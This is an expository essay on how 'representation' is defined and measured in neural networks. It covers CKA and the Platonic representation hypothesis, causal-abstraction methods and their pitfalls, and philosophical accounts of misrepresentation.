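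$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & -2\\ 0 & 2 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & -2\\ 1 & 1 & -2\\ -2 & -2 & 4\end{pmatrix},$$

and the score is $36/\sqrt{40 \times 36} \approx 0.95$.

The two layers have an almost perfect CKA score, although the second doesn't distinguish dogs from wolves. The difference between animals and cars accounts for most of the variance in the first layer, so it dominates the score. Training tends to give easy properties a larger share of a layer's activations than hard ones, so a high CKA may mainly reflect similarity in how the layers represent the easy properties.

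Multiplying the first layer's second unit by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves every output the same. But the CKA between the layer and its rescaled copy is only 0.34, and the dog's nearest neighbour in the copy is the car. By this measure, the layer is much closer to one that lacks a distinction than to a copy that produces the same outputs.

Each measure disregards different changes to the activations:

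| Measure | Changes that never affect the score |
|---|---|
| Dot products between activations | Rotations and reflections, including any reordering of units |
| CKA | The same, plus shifting all activations equally or multiplying them all by one number |
| Rank correlation between tables of distances | Any change that keeps all the distances in the same order |
| Overlap between lists of nearest neighbours | Any change that keeps each input's neighbours |
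| Canonical correlation analysis | Any invertible linear map |

Kornblith and colleagues prove that a similarity measure that ignores every invertible linear map fails when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. Some linear map then turns almost any set of activations into any other, so the measure gives all such layers the same score. The reason to ignore these maps is that the next layer's weights can compensate for them. But Kornblith and colleagues also point out that gradient descent is sensitive to the scale of different directions, and that networks trained from different random starts end up with similar large principal components.

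*Contravariance Theory* (2026) emphasises a drawback of keeping scale. Rescaling or duplicating units changes raw CKA, so networks that match exactly in the theory's sense may not score highly unless those differences are removed first. The arguments for and against keeping scale both seem right, but for different purposes. Scale is evidence about how training shaped a network, but a poor guide to whether two networks compute the same thing.

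### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used such measures to argue that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They call this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only shadows of the real world. Images and texts correspond to the shadows.

Their main measure is the overlap between lists of nearest neighbours. For each input $i$, let $S_f(i)$ be the $k$ inputs whose activations in one network are most similar to its own, and $S_g(i)$ the corresponding list for the other network. The score for $n$ inputs is

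$$m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}.$$

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with $k = 10$. The models differed in architecture, training data and objective. Those that did well on more of 19 other classification tasks were also more like one another in which photographs they represented as similar.

Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models. They gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then compared the resulting lists of ten nearest neighbours. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models. The highest score for any pair was 0.16, so on average the two lists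 had fewer than two members in common. Unrelated lists would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates weak agreement or strong agreement with some noise.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* first tried CKA, found only a very weak trend, and switched to a measure based on nearest neighbours. It defends the switch by noting that CKA also counts the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, which may not matter. That is reasonable, but the evidence then concerns neighbours and not the whole pattern of similarities.

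Huh and colleagues propose three pressures that could make networks' representations converge. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. None of these explains why the representations would converge on a model of reality, so Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument.

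It concerns an idealised world made of discrete events. Each event has exactly one image and exactly one text, and neither loses any information about it. A network learns to judge whether two observations occurred close together in time or came from random moments. The best such network gives observations $a$ and $b$ activations whose dot product is

$$f(a)\cdot f(b) = \log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)} + c,$$

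where $P(a,b)$ is the probability that they occur together and $c$ is a constant. The logarithm is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict. Since images and texts correspond one to one with events, the probabilities are the same for both. A network trained on images and one trained on texts therefore learn the same similarity matrix, up to a constant, and this matrix describes how the events themselves occur together.

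A study of colours by Huh and colleagues gives the argument some support. They counted how often pairs of colours appeared within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and arranged the colours so that those often found together were close. This layout resembled the layout for human colour perception and those they obtained from language models' activations for 20 colour words.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real images and texts do not correspond one to one. No image conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and a description of a solar eclipse leaves out much of what an observer sees. They suggest that the amount of information images and texts share limits how closely models can agree.

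A later theorem by Balestriero and LeCun allows the record to be lossy. According to Kutlu's summary in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026), networks trained separately on different media learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if each training pair consists of two independent observations of one scene. The theorem covers networks that learn to predict one observation's activation from another's, but not networks trained on ordinary next-word prediction. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) reports experiments in which the score of text models trained on suitable pairs rose from 0.090 to 0.115 as the number of images behind the texts grew from 0.41 million to 50.9 million. With unsuitable pairs, the score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 even as the amount of data grew.

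### What remains after correcting for model size

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that larger models can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. One reason is that their layers are wider. When a layer has many more units than there are inputs, unrelated activation vectors are nearly perpendicular. Its similarity matrix then has large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere, and any two matrices of that kind resemble each other. The chance CKA between two unrelated layers grows roughly in proportion to the number of units divided by the number of inputs. In the comparisons between vision and language models, this ratio went as high as 8. For lists of $k$ neighbours drawn from $n$ inputs, the chance score is $k/(n-1)$, whatever the width.

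Depth also inflates scores, because deeper models offer more pairs of layers to choose from, and the highest score that arises by chance tends to increase with the number of pairs.

Their correction shuffles the captions so that they no longer belong to the images, then repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of the best pair of layers. Many shuffles show what scores arise by chance. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5 per cent of shuffles exceed, the corrected score is

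$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\, 0\right),$$

which is still 1 for a perfect match.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the original 1,024 images and captions. The correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45, and CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. The correlation for neighbour lists stayed at about 0.85. A version of CKA that counts only small distances showed no alignment after correction, so the similarity between models extended to which items were neighbours but not to how far away they were.

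Gröger and colleagues instead propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which networks converge on which inputs are neighbours. They call this a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since networks that agreed on the whole pattern of similarities would also agree on neighbours. But it is a much weaker claim, because networks could agree on neighbours and still disagree about most of the distances between inputs.

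Vision and language models may agree only on broad groups of inputs, rather than on close neighbours. When $k$ is 10 and the collection has 1,024 inputs, the neighbours are the nearest 1 per cent, and the nearest photograph to a picture of a car may be any other vehicle. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million images with captions and kept $k$ at 10. The score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores for pairs of vision models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62, so the larger collection alone doesn't explain the fall. When $k$ grew to 1 per cent of the collection, the score for images and text was stable. In a larger collection, a car's nearest neighbour might be a car photographed from the same angle in a vision model, but a caption about the same make in a language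 model.

Richer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but not to the level found between vision models. On a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, agreement stopped improving once captions reached 100 to 250 words. It reached 83 to 92 per cent of the agreement between vision models when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the largest differences, but only 51 to 58 per cent when measured by the rank order of all the distances.

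Researchers still disagree about whether language models' representations keep becoming more similar to those of vision models as the language models improve. Koepke and colleagues found that the trend levelled off for recent models on tests of reasoning and knowledge. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) traced this partly to poor captions. With detailed captions written by people, they found a correlation of 0.66 between alignment and scores on a test of general knowledge, across 21 language models. The correlation was still 0.59 when they cut the captions to a tenth of their length. Scores on mathematics problems showed no significant correlation with alignment. Alignment between the best vision and language models exceeded 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. These figures again come from ten neighbours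 among 1,024 inputs, so they don't conflict with the collapse in alignment in larger collections.

Captions can also change which model appears most aligned. Kutlu treats a single caption as a noisy measurement of a scene, since different people mention different things. A sentence encoder with 22 million weights scored higher than every language model with 7 billion weights on raw CKA with single captions. After a correction based on several captions for each video clip, it scored lower than the Pythia language models. Its raw score was high partly because it responded consistently to different captions of the same scene.

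The evidence supports a modest convergence, in which models trained on images and models trained on text represent the same broad kinds of things as similar to one another.

### From similar models to a similar world

Agreement between two models doesn't establish that either matches the world. In *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, Ramidi and Scharp (2026) separate three claims: that models share a structure, that the structure is accurate, and that it represents the fundamental structure of reality. They accept the first, take no position on the second and reject the third. In one of their examples, the English vector for "dragon" lies near those for "serpent" and "monster", and the vector for the Portuguese word has matching neighbours, even though dragons don't exist.

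Philosophers have a more careful account of how a pattern of relations could represent something. A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with external things so that relations among the states correspond to relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. For instance, each place cell in a rat's brain responds to a particular location, and cells for adjacent locations tend to be active together, so closeness in space corresponds to joint activity. In some models of navigation, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest route to a goal.

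Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, applies this account to models trained only on text. The account seems promising for these models because they have no cameras or other senses to connect their states to objects. Structural correspondences do exist in several language models, where the activations for colour words partly mirror the similarities between the colours. Other models have directions along which the activations for events follow the order of their dates.

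The standard objection is that correspondences are too easy to find. We can pair any ten activations with any ten cities at random, then define one activation as "preceding" another whenever its city lies further north. This relation among the activations matches the north-south order of the cities, and we could define one like it for any other ten objects. Even if we allow only natural relations such as distance, correspondences can still arise by chance. Williams imagines that distances between states of a frog's brain happen to match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, in which case the frog would represent the asteroids if correspondence were enough.

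Most defenders of the account reply that a correspondence counts only if the system exploits it. Williams divides this into two requirements. The system's processing must be causally sensitive to the internal relation, and its success at some task must depend on how well that relation matches the external one. The invented relation fails the first requirement because nothing in the network responds to it. The frog's brain might respond to distances between its states, but the frog case fails the second requirement because the frog's success at any task doesn't depend on asteroids.

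Some evidence of causal sensitivity comes from language models. Merullo and colleagues extracted a vector that a model added when it moved from "Poland" to "Warsaw". Adding the same vector when the model processed "China" made it favour "Beijing". This worked similarly for many other countries, but had no effect in 37 per cent of cases. The result suggests that the model uses the offset between a country and its capital, but doesn't show that it uses distances in activation space in general.

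Success is harder to establish, because word statistics are a rival explanation. Writers use the words for similar colours in similar ways, so activations that mirror how colour words are used will also mirror the colours. The model might exploit only the match with word use.

Williams proposes an experiment to distinguish a layer's match with the facts from its match with word statistics. The researcher would alter the layer's activations to strengthen each match in a separate condition, then compare the effects on performance. This requires cases where facts and statistics differ. For example, "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with its capital, Canberra.

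According to Williams, what counts as good performance depends on how the model was trained. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people noticed, "Warsaw" would still be the most likely next word, but it would be the wrong answer to a question about the capital. A model that said "Warsaw" would be succeeding if it was trained only to predict text, but failing if it was further trained on human ratings of accuracy.

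Chen and colleagues ran the closest existing experiment. They moved activations for city names away from the positions that matched the cities' real coordinates, and the models got worse at naming the countries the cities are in. But they didn't test the activations' match with word statistics for comparison, and they scored answers by whether they were factually correct, although the models had learned only to predict text. Williams concludes that text-only models could represent the world this way, but that nobody has yet shown that they do.

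### Why alignment can't say what is represented

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, published in July, Landau and Keren (2026) raise a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis. They accept "representation" as an engineering term, but argue that alignment scores compare activations with activations, which can't establish what any activation is about. Such a comparison can't distinguish a state that represents dogs from one that represents whatever tends to cause it, including a horse in poor light.

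In the three-input example, the dog and the wolf have the same similarity to the car and equal entries on the diagonal of the matrix $K$. Swapping the two animals would leave the matrix unchanged, so we can't tell from $K$ which activation belongs to the dog.

Larger sets of inputs rarely have such symmetries, and a detailed pattern can greatly narrow the possibilities. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Schnaus and colleagues that matched images to class names using only the similarities within a vision model and within a language model. With no paired examples, the method correctly classified 51.1 per cent of images from ten classes, where guessing would give 10 per cent. But the experimenters supplied the ten names, and because the method finds the best pairing between two lists, it would have produced a pairing even if the right names had been missing.

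Landau and Keren also cite the correction for model size as a practical example of their problem, but this reads too much into the result. Gröger and colleagues corrected for chance similarity between two sets of activations, and even a perfectly corrected score would not determine what the activations represent. Landau and Keren's main argument doesn't depend on this example. It is also compatible with a weaker reading of the Platonic hypothesis, in which models converge on similar statistics of their data and nothing follows about the structure of reality.

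For a stronger claim, Landau and Keren would require researchers to identify the particular states that carry content, trace what later parts of the network do with them, and explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task. Williams's proposed experiment would provide some of this evidence, because it changes the relations among activations and measures the effect on the model's answers.

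## Representation as a variable the network computes with

Many interpretability researchers define representation by the effects of changing activations, rather than by comparing activations with each other. They say that part of an activation represents a variable in an algorithm if changing that part affects the network's behaviour in the same way that changing the variable would affect the algorithm's. To apply this definition, a researcher needs a specific algorithm to compare the network with.

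### Swapping one value at a time

For example, Geiger and colleagues use an algorithm that judges whether two pairs of numbers are alike, meaning that the numbers are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. It has two intermediate variables. The first, $s_1$, is 1 if the numbers in the first pair are equal and 0 otherwise, and $s_2$ records the same for the second pair. The algorithm outputs "same" if $s_1 = s_2$ and "different" if not.

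An *interchange intervention* needs two inputs, a *base* and a *source*. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base but gives one variable the value it takes on the source. On the base (1,0,1,1), $s_1$ is 0, $s_2$ is 1 and the answer is "different". On the source (1,1,0,1), $s_1$ is 1. Putting that value into the base run makes both variables 1, which changes the answer to "same".

The same swap works in the hand-built network for this task, where the first-layer units A and B respond to a gap in the first pair. On the base input, A is 1 and B is 0, while on the source input both are 0. Copying the source's values for A and B into the base run leaves every first-layer unit at 0, so the network also outputs "same".

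*Interchange-intervention accuracy* is the share of base–source pairs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's. For A and B together, it is 100 per cent on inputs made of zeros and ones. An algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of a network if some mapping translates the network's states and interventions into the algorithm's so that every intervention has matching effects in both. Researchers usually test only swaps of values that real inputs produce. *Causal Abstraction* expresses steering, sparse autoencoders and many other interpretability methods in these terms.

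The test can fail where decoding succeeds, as it does for unit G in the second layer. G is zero exactly when the first pair is equal, so a probe could read $s_1$ from it perfectly, and the output depends on it. Yet swapping G alone gives an accuracy of only 62.5 per cent. That figure includes cases where the base and source agree on $s_1$, in which the swap changes nothing and the network is always right. When they disagree, it is right only a quarter of the time. Units E and F also carry information about the first pair, and the swap does not change them.

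### Distributed alignment search

Trained networks rarely keep a variable in units of its own, so researchers first re-describe the activations with an *alignment map* $\phi$, an invertible function. They swap some of the new coordinates and then undo the map:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\mathrm{swap}(\phi(h_{\text{base}}),\, \phi(h_{\text{source}}))\big).$$

In the hand-built network, $\phi$ could rotate the plane of A and B by 45 degrees, so that one new coordinate is proportional to A + B. Swapping that coordinate alone also gives 100 per cent accuracy, because the second layer uses only the sum of A and B. In the example above, the swap sets A to 0.5 and B to −0.5. The network still gives the right answer, even though no ReLU unit can produce a negative activation.

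*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced *distributed alignment search*, which learns the map:

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, chooses a layer, and decides how many coordinates to assign to each variable.
2. Starting from some initial rotation, the method draws a base and a source, swaps the coordinates for one or more variables, and runs the rest of the network.
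3. It compares the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to reduce the mismatch, while the network's own weights stay fixed.
5. The researcher measures interchange-intervention accuracy on new pairs.

*Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the method so that it also learns how many coordinates each variable needs.

In a network trained on the two-pairs task, no grouping of units matched the algorithm, but a rotation of their activations did. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments for equality and for a second relation, whether one word entails another. The vehicle for entailment consisted of parts that identified the individual words, but the vehicle for equality had no such parts, which suggests that the network had formed a variable for equality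 itself.

### Why unrestricted maps fit every algorithm

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, worked out what happens if it can be any invertible function. Their theorem makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
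- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- For every layer and every possible answer, some activation of that layer leads to that answer.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task is a causal abstraction of the network, at least for swaps of values that inputs can produce.

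A small circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows how this can happen. One of its units holds $s_1$. Another holds the final answer, 1 for "same" and 0 for "different", and the output copies this unit, so it never uses the first. Now let $\phi$ keep the first unit and replace the second with a coordinate that is 1 if the two units are equal and 0 if they aren't. This coordinate always equals $s_2$. If we replace $s_1$ with its value from another input and undo the map, the second unit takes the correct answer for the new combination. The interchange-intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, but $s_1$ and $s_2$ are compared inside $\phi^{-1}$, after the circuit has finished its own comparison.

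No linear map could pass this test by swapping a single coordinate, because a new value of $s_1$ has to raise the second unit on some inputs and lower it on others, and a fixed direction can't do both.

The general proof works similarly. Since each activation comes from only one input, $\phi$ can put a variable's value in one coordinate and everything else the algorithm uses in the other coordinates. After a swap, $\phi^{-1}$ maps the new combination to an activation that leads to the algorithm's answer. The third assumption guarantees that such an activation exists.

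The second assumption also matters, and the hand-built network violates it because its first layer keeps only the differences within pairs. An algorithm might store the first number and compare it with the second later. Replacing the stored number with 1 should then make the pair (0,0) unequal but leave (1,1) equal. The network has the same activation for both pairs, so no map, however complex, can give both answers. Transformers with random weights almost certainly satisfy the assumption if they compute with unlimited precision.

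Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the *non-linear representation dilemma*. Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in another format, such as the onion codes in small recurrent networks. But if they allow any map, every algorithm fits, so they learn nothing from finding a fit.

### Untrained networks that pass the test

The theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent could find one. They first trained networks with three layers of 16 units to over 99 per cent accuracy on a version of the two-pairs task in which each item is a list of four numbers. With linear maps, the match with the algorithm got much worse in the third layer, as in earlier work. With nonlinear maps, built from an invertible neural network, the match was almost perfect in every layer. The usual conclusion that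 the two equalities are easier to locate in early layers therefore depends on the choice of map.

They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached over 80 per cent interchange-intervention accuracy in the first layer. For one algorithm, which stores the first item itself, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent even in trained networks. Further experiments suggested that the activations contained the information but the map was too small to use it.

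The other task was *indirect object identification*, in which a text introduces two people, Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model should continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The models were Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two largest learned the task.

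With a nonlinear map, untrained models of every size matched the algorithm perfectly. The two small models that never learned the task also matched it after training, though less accurately than before training. In the largest model, an eight-layer map gave a nearly perfect match throughout training, although the model only began to solve the task around step 3,000.

This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. It is possible because the score measures only the model's answers after a swap. If the base and the source are the same text, the swap changes nothing, whichever map is used, and an untrained model gives its usual wrong answer. Randomly drawn pairs almost never contain the same text twice, so this failure barely affects the score. Researchers can detect it by also reporting the model's accuracy without interventions, as Sutter and colleagues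 did.

### Putnam's rock and the appeal to prediction

This problem also arises in an older philosophical debate about what it takes for a physical object to run a program. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) summarises Hilary Putnam's argument that a rock seems to run every program, because it passes through a series of physical states and we can pair each state with a step of any program we like. The usual reply is that an object runs a program only if it would also have behaved as the program does on other inputs. Interchange interventions test counterfactual claims of this kind. But Putnam also argued that someone free to group physical states in any way could match the counterfactuals too. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem about alignment maps as an even stronger argument of this type.

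They respond by defining implementation relative to a class of permitted re-descriptions. They accept that a match under *any* class counts as implementation in a minimal sense, because someone who knows the map can control the network in every way the algorithm predicts. On their view of causal explanation, that control is what a causal claim must provide. But they hold that some true claims of implementation explain little.

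They argue that we almost never want to explain one fixed list of behaviours. Suppose a child can judge whether two pairs are alike when one pair is shapes and the other is faces. If we explain this by the algorithm with $s_1$ and $s_2$, we should expect the child to handle arrows too, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, we would conclude that the child has a narrower variable than "same". An alignment map that works only for the inputs used to construct it gives us no basis for predicting behaviour on new kinds of input.

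The theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on unseen inputs. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the constructed map as an extreme form of overfitting. Their learned map worked on new texts with familiar names but failed when the training and test texts used different names, so an ordinary test set is too easy a check.

Some evidence supports the link with prediction. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether language models would answer correctly on unfamiliar kinds of input. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two amounts might be given the same question in Turkish lira. In such cases, predictions based on variables identified through interventions were more reliable than those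 based on features chosen without regard to their causal role. This supports using causal variables, but the alignment maps were all linear, so the result doesn't show whether a nonlinear map could do as well.

### Linear maps can mislead too

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed in November that restricting researchers to linear maps is not an adequate safeguard, although it blocks the general theorem and had seemed adequate for a while.

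Suppose one coordinate of an activation records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (1), and later layers ignore it. The model writes "are" next if a second coordinate is positive and "is" if it is negative. "The man" gives (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" gives (1, −0.5), so both correctly lead to "is". An experiment then replaces the component of "the man" along (1, 1) with that of "the woman". This changes the activation to (0, 0.5), and the model writes "are". The experiment seems to show that gender determines whether the verb is plural, although no part of the model computes the verb's number from gender.

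Sutter, Yao and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*. The alignment map joins a direction that distinguishes the inputs to an unrelated direction that steers the output. They prove that linear maps can do this whenever the two directions exist and the activations are well enough separated, and prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They found the gender effect in a Pythia model with a billion weights, using a rotation followed by a linear transformation of only two coordinates.

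That result does little harm by itself, because nobody would believe it. The other example is more worrying, because researchers had proposed the variable as a plausible one. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might use a variable that records whether to carry a one. If it does, replacing that variable's value with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map succeeded, including on sums it had not been trained on.

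Deleting the two dimensions involved lowered the model's accuracy at arithmetic only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Accuracy should have collapsed if the model needed them. Deleting random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1 per cent. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't compute with the variable, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. In a map of activation space, the direction that separated sums with and without a carry was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer, which is further evidence against the variable. By contrast, for agreement between subject and verb, which the model does compute, the activations already lay in the regions that produced the matching verbs. The researchers could also use the carry direction to change answers by amounts other than ten.

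In an earlier dispute over a special case, Makelov and colleagues showed in 2024 that a swap can work by combining a direction that later layers ignore with one that is normally inactive. Wu and colleagues replied that a genuine representation may also lie partly along ignored directions. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't answer the objection to the carry variable, which is that the map joins two directions the model doesn't connect.

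### How many explanations fit one small network

Another problem remains even with the simplest maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough that they could enumerate the candidate explanations.

They first tested what was left after removing every possible combination of units and connections, and found 85 circuits that still computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each unit in a circuit as a logic gate consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 interpretations per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two different algorithms for exclusive-or and looked for groups of units that matched the algorithms' variables. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange-intervention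 accuracy, including some for each algorithm. The matches used the network's own units, so banning complex alignment maps would not have removed them.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between algorithms and units rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

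These totals somewhat overstate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different parts of the network, so a variable that one layer computes and the next passes on would produce two incompatible explanations. Exclusive-or is also easy to reproduce, because it has only four input combinations, apart from the small amount of noise they added. The matches to two different algorithms are stronger evidence of disagreement.

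The problem persists in language models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found structurally different but interchangeable circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of models. Alternative explanations were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Setting neurons to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than giving them values from other inputs.

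Whether it matters that different explanations match a network equally well depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. A developer who only wants to predict or control a model can use either of two explanations that work equally well. But someone who says that a network represents $s_1$ is making a claim about that network, and an equally good match to an algorithm without $s_1$ is a reason to doubt the claim.

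### When two explanations are the same

Some of the many explanations may be versions of one another. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. With this definition, researchers can ask whether two models work the same way before anyone has described how either works.

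The method makes variants of each model by altering parts that don't contribute to the behaviour. It then checks whether two variants of one model resemble each other more than they resemble the other model, measured by how well a linear map relates their activations. The score is 0 if they always do and 1 if they do half the time.

They calibrated it on transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of their hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each had 100 implementations. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01. On indirect object identification, GPT-2 models averaged 0.73 with each other and Pythia models averaged 0.92, but pairs across the two families averaged only 0.13. This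 fits earlier work that found different circuits in the two families, although two of the Pythia models resembled GPT-2 more than expected.

This could save a lot of work, since a researcher might study a small model instead of a large one. But it doesn't escape the dilemma, because which networks count as implementing an interpretation depends on the permitted alignment maps. Sun and Toneva acknowledge that if all maps are allowed, almost any network implements any interpretation. To produce the variants, a researcher also has to know which parts of the model are irrelevant.

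### Which restrictions are principled

Linear maps, like linear probes, are a sensible default because the next layer can easily use the variables they extract. But a network could also use a variable that is encoded nonlinearly, and the carry example shows that a linear match may be spurious.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) uses the meaning of an intervention to restrict how a representation may be re-described. Suppose a researcher has already divided the coordinates into blocks, each of which stands for one concept. The paper proves that the largest class of re-descriptions that preserves every causal abstraction built on those blocks consists of invertible changes within blocks, followed by a reordering of coordinates. A change that mixes blocks can alter what an intervention does. If the new coordinates are the exclusive-or of $x_1$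 and $x_2$, and $x_2$ itself, then "set $x_1$ to 0" becomes "copy the second coordinate into the first", which no longer sets anything to a fixed value.

This restriction has a better rationale than linearity, because it permits complicated functions inside a block and forbids only those that mix variables. If each unit is its own block, it rules out the map that made the two-unit circuit appear to compare $s_1$ with $s_2$. However, the restriction doesn't identify the blocks. Distributed alignment search looks for them by mixing units, so the theorem can protect an alignment only if researchers already have good reason to accept it.

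Tests of the alignment are more useful for that, and they apply to any class of maps. Testing on new names revealed the problem with the nonlinear map for indirect object identification, and deleting the supposed variable revealed the problem with the carry. If a network computes with a variable, the variable should work for inputs the researcher didn't plan for, and the network should do worse without it unless it has a backup.

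Comparison with the untrained network is just as important, because a map that fits equally well before training can't be evidence of anything the network learned. In the largest Pythia model, this comparison favours linear maps, because their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own ability, while the eight-layer map already fitted before training. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear representation here but say they can't formally justify it. They note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

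## Representation as a state with content that can be wrong

A successful interchange intervention shows that part of an activation affects the output in the way an algorithm predicts. Many philosophers also require that this part be capable of misrepresenting something before they call it a representation. For example, a street map may show a bridge that no longer exists. The map's content doesn't match the city, and that mismatch explains why a driver who trusts the map gets lost.

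Neuroscientists use the word "representation" both with and without the requirement that its content can be wrong. *Three aspects of representation in neuroscience* (Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022) distinguishes correlational, causal and teleological (purpose-related) uses. Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news service, illustrates the three with neurons that fire whenever a mouse sees a predator.

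| Use | What it requires | In the mouse | Closest definition for neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlational | The neural state goes with something in the environment | The neurons fire when a predator appears | Decodable information |
| Causal | The state also produces behaviour related to that thing | The firing makes the mouse hide | A variable the network computes with |
| Teleological | The state and the behaviour also have a purpose | The firing exists so that the mouse survives | A state with content that can be wrong |

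Suppose a falling leaf sets off the neurons and the mouse hides. The correlation between their firing and predators becomes slightly weaker, and the firing still causes hiding. Only the neurons' purpose gives us a reason to call this a false alarm.

Researchers don't always make clear which use of "representation" they intend. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Among other things, they tested whether evidence that a brain response has a function changes how people describe it. According to the podcast Brain Inspired, they concluded that the field's use of the term is confused and unclear.

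Information alone can't supply a standard for when a representation is wrong. In *Use and usability*, Baker and colleagues describe a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image from left to right. At first, this person reaches to the left for objects on the right. Yet the activity in their visual system carries as much information about the scene as it would without the glasses, so measuring the information wouldn't reveal the error.

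### The disjunction problem

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave this difficulty its best-known form, the *disjunction problem*. Suppose a unit in an image classifier is active for dogs and also for horses in poor light. We would like to say that it represents dogs and misrepresents the horses. But if a unit represents whatever reliably activates it, this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and its response to the horses is correct. By the same reasoning, any other error would count as correct detection of something more complicated.

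Measures of information give a higher score to the more complicated property. Suppose that, of 1,000 photographs, 500 show dogs, 20 show horses in poor light, and the unit is active for exactly those 520. Its activation carries about 0.88 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a dog, and almost 1 bit about whether it shows a dog or a horse in poor light.

A stricter notion of information doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that for the philosopher Fred Dretske, carrying information is *factive*, meaning that a state can carry the information that a dog is present only if one is. Representations can be wrong, so representing must be something other than carrying information in this sense.

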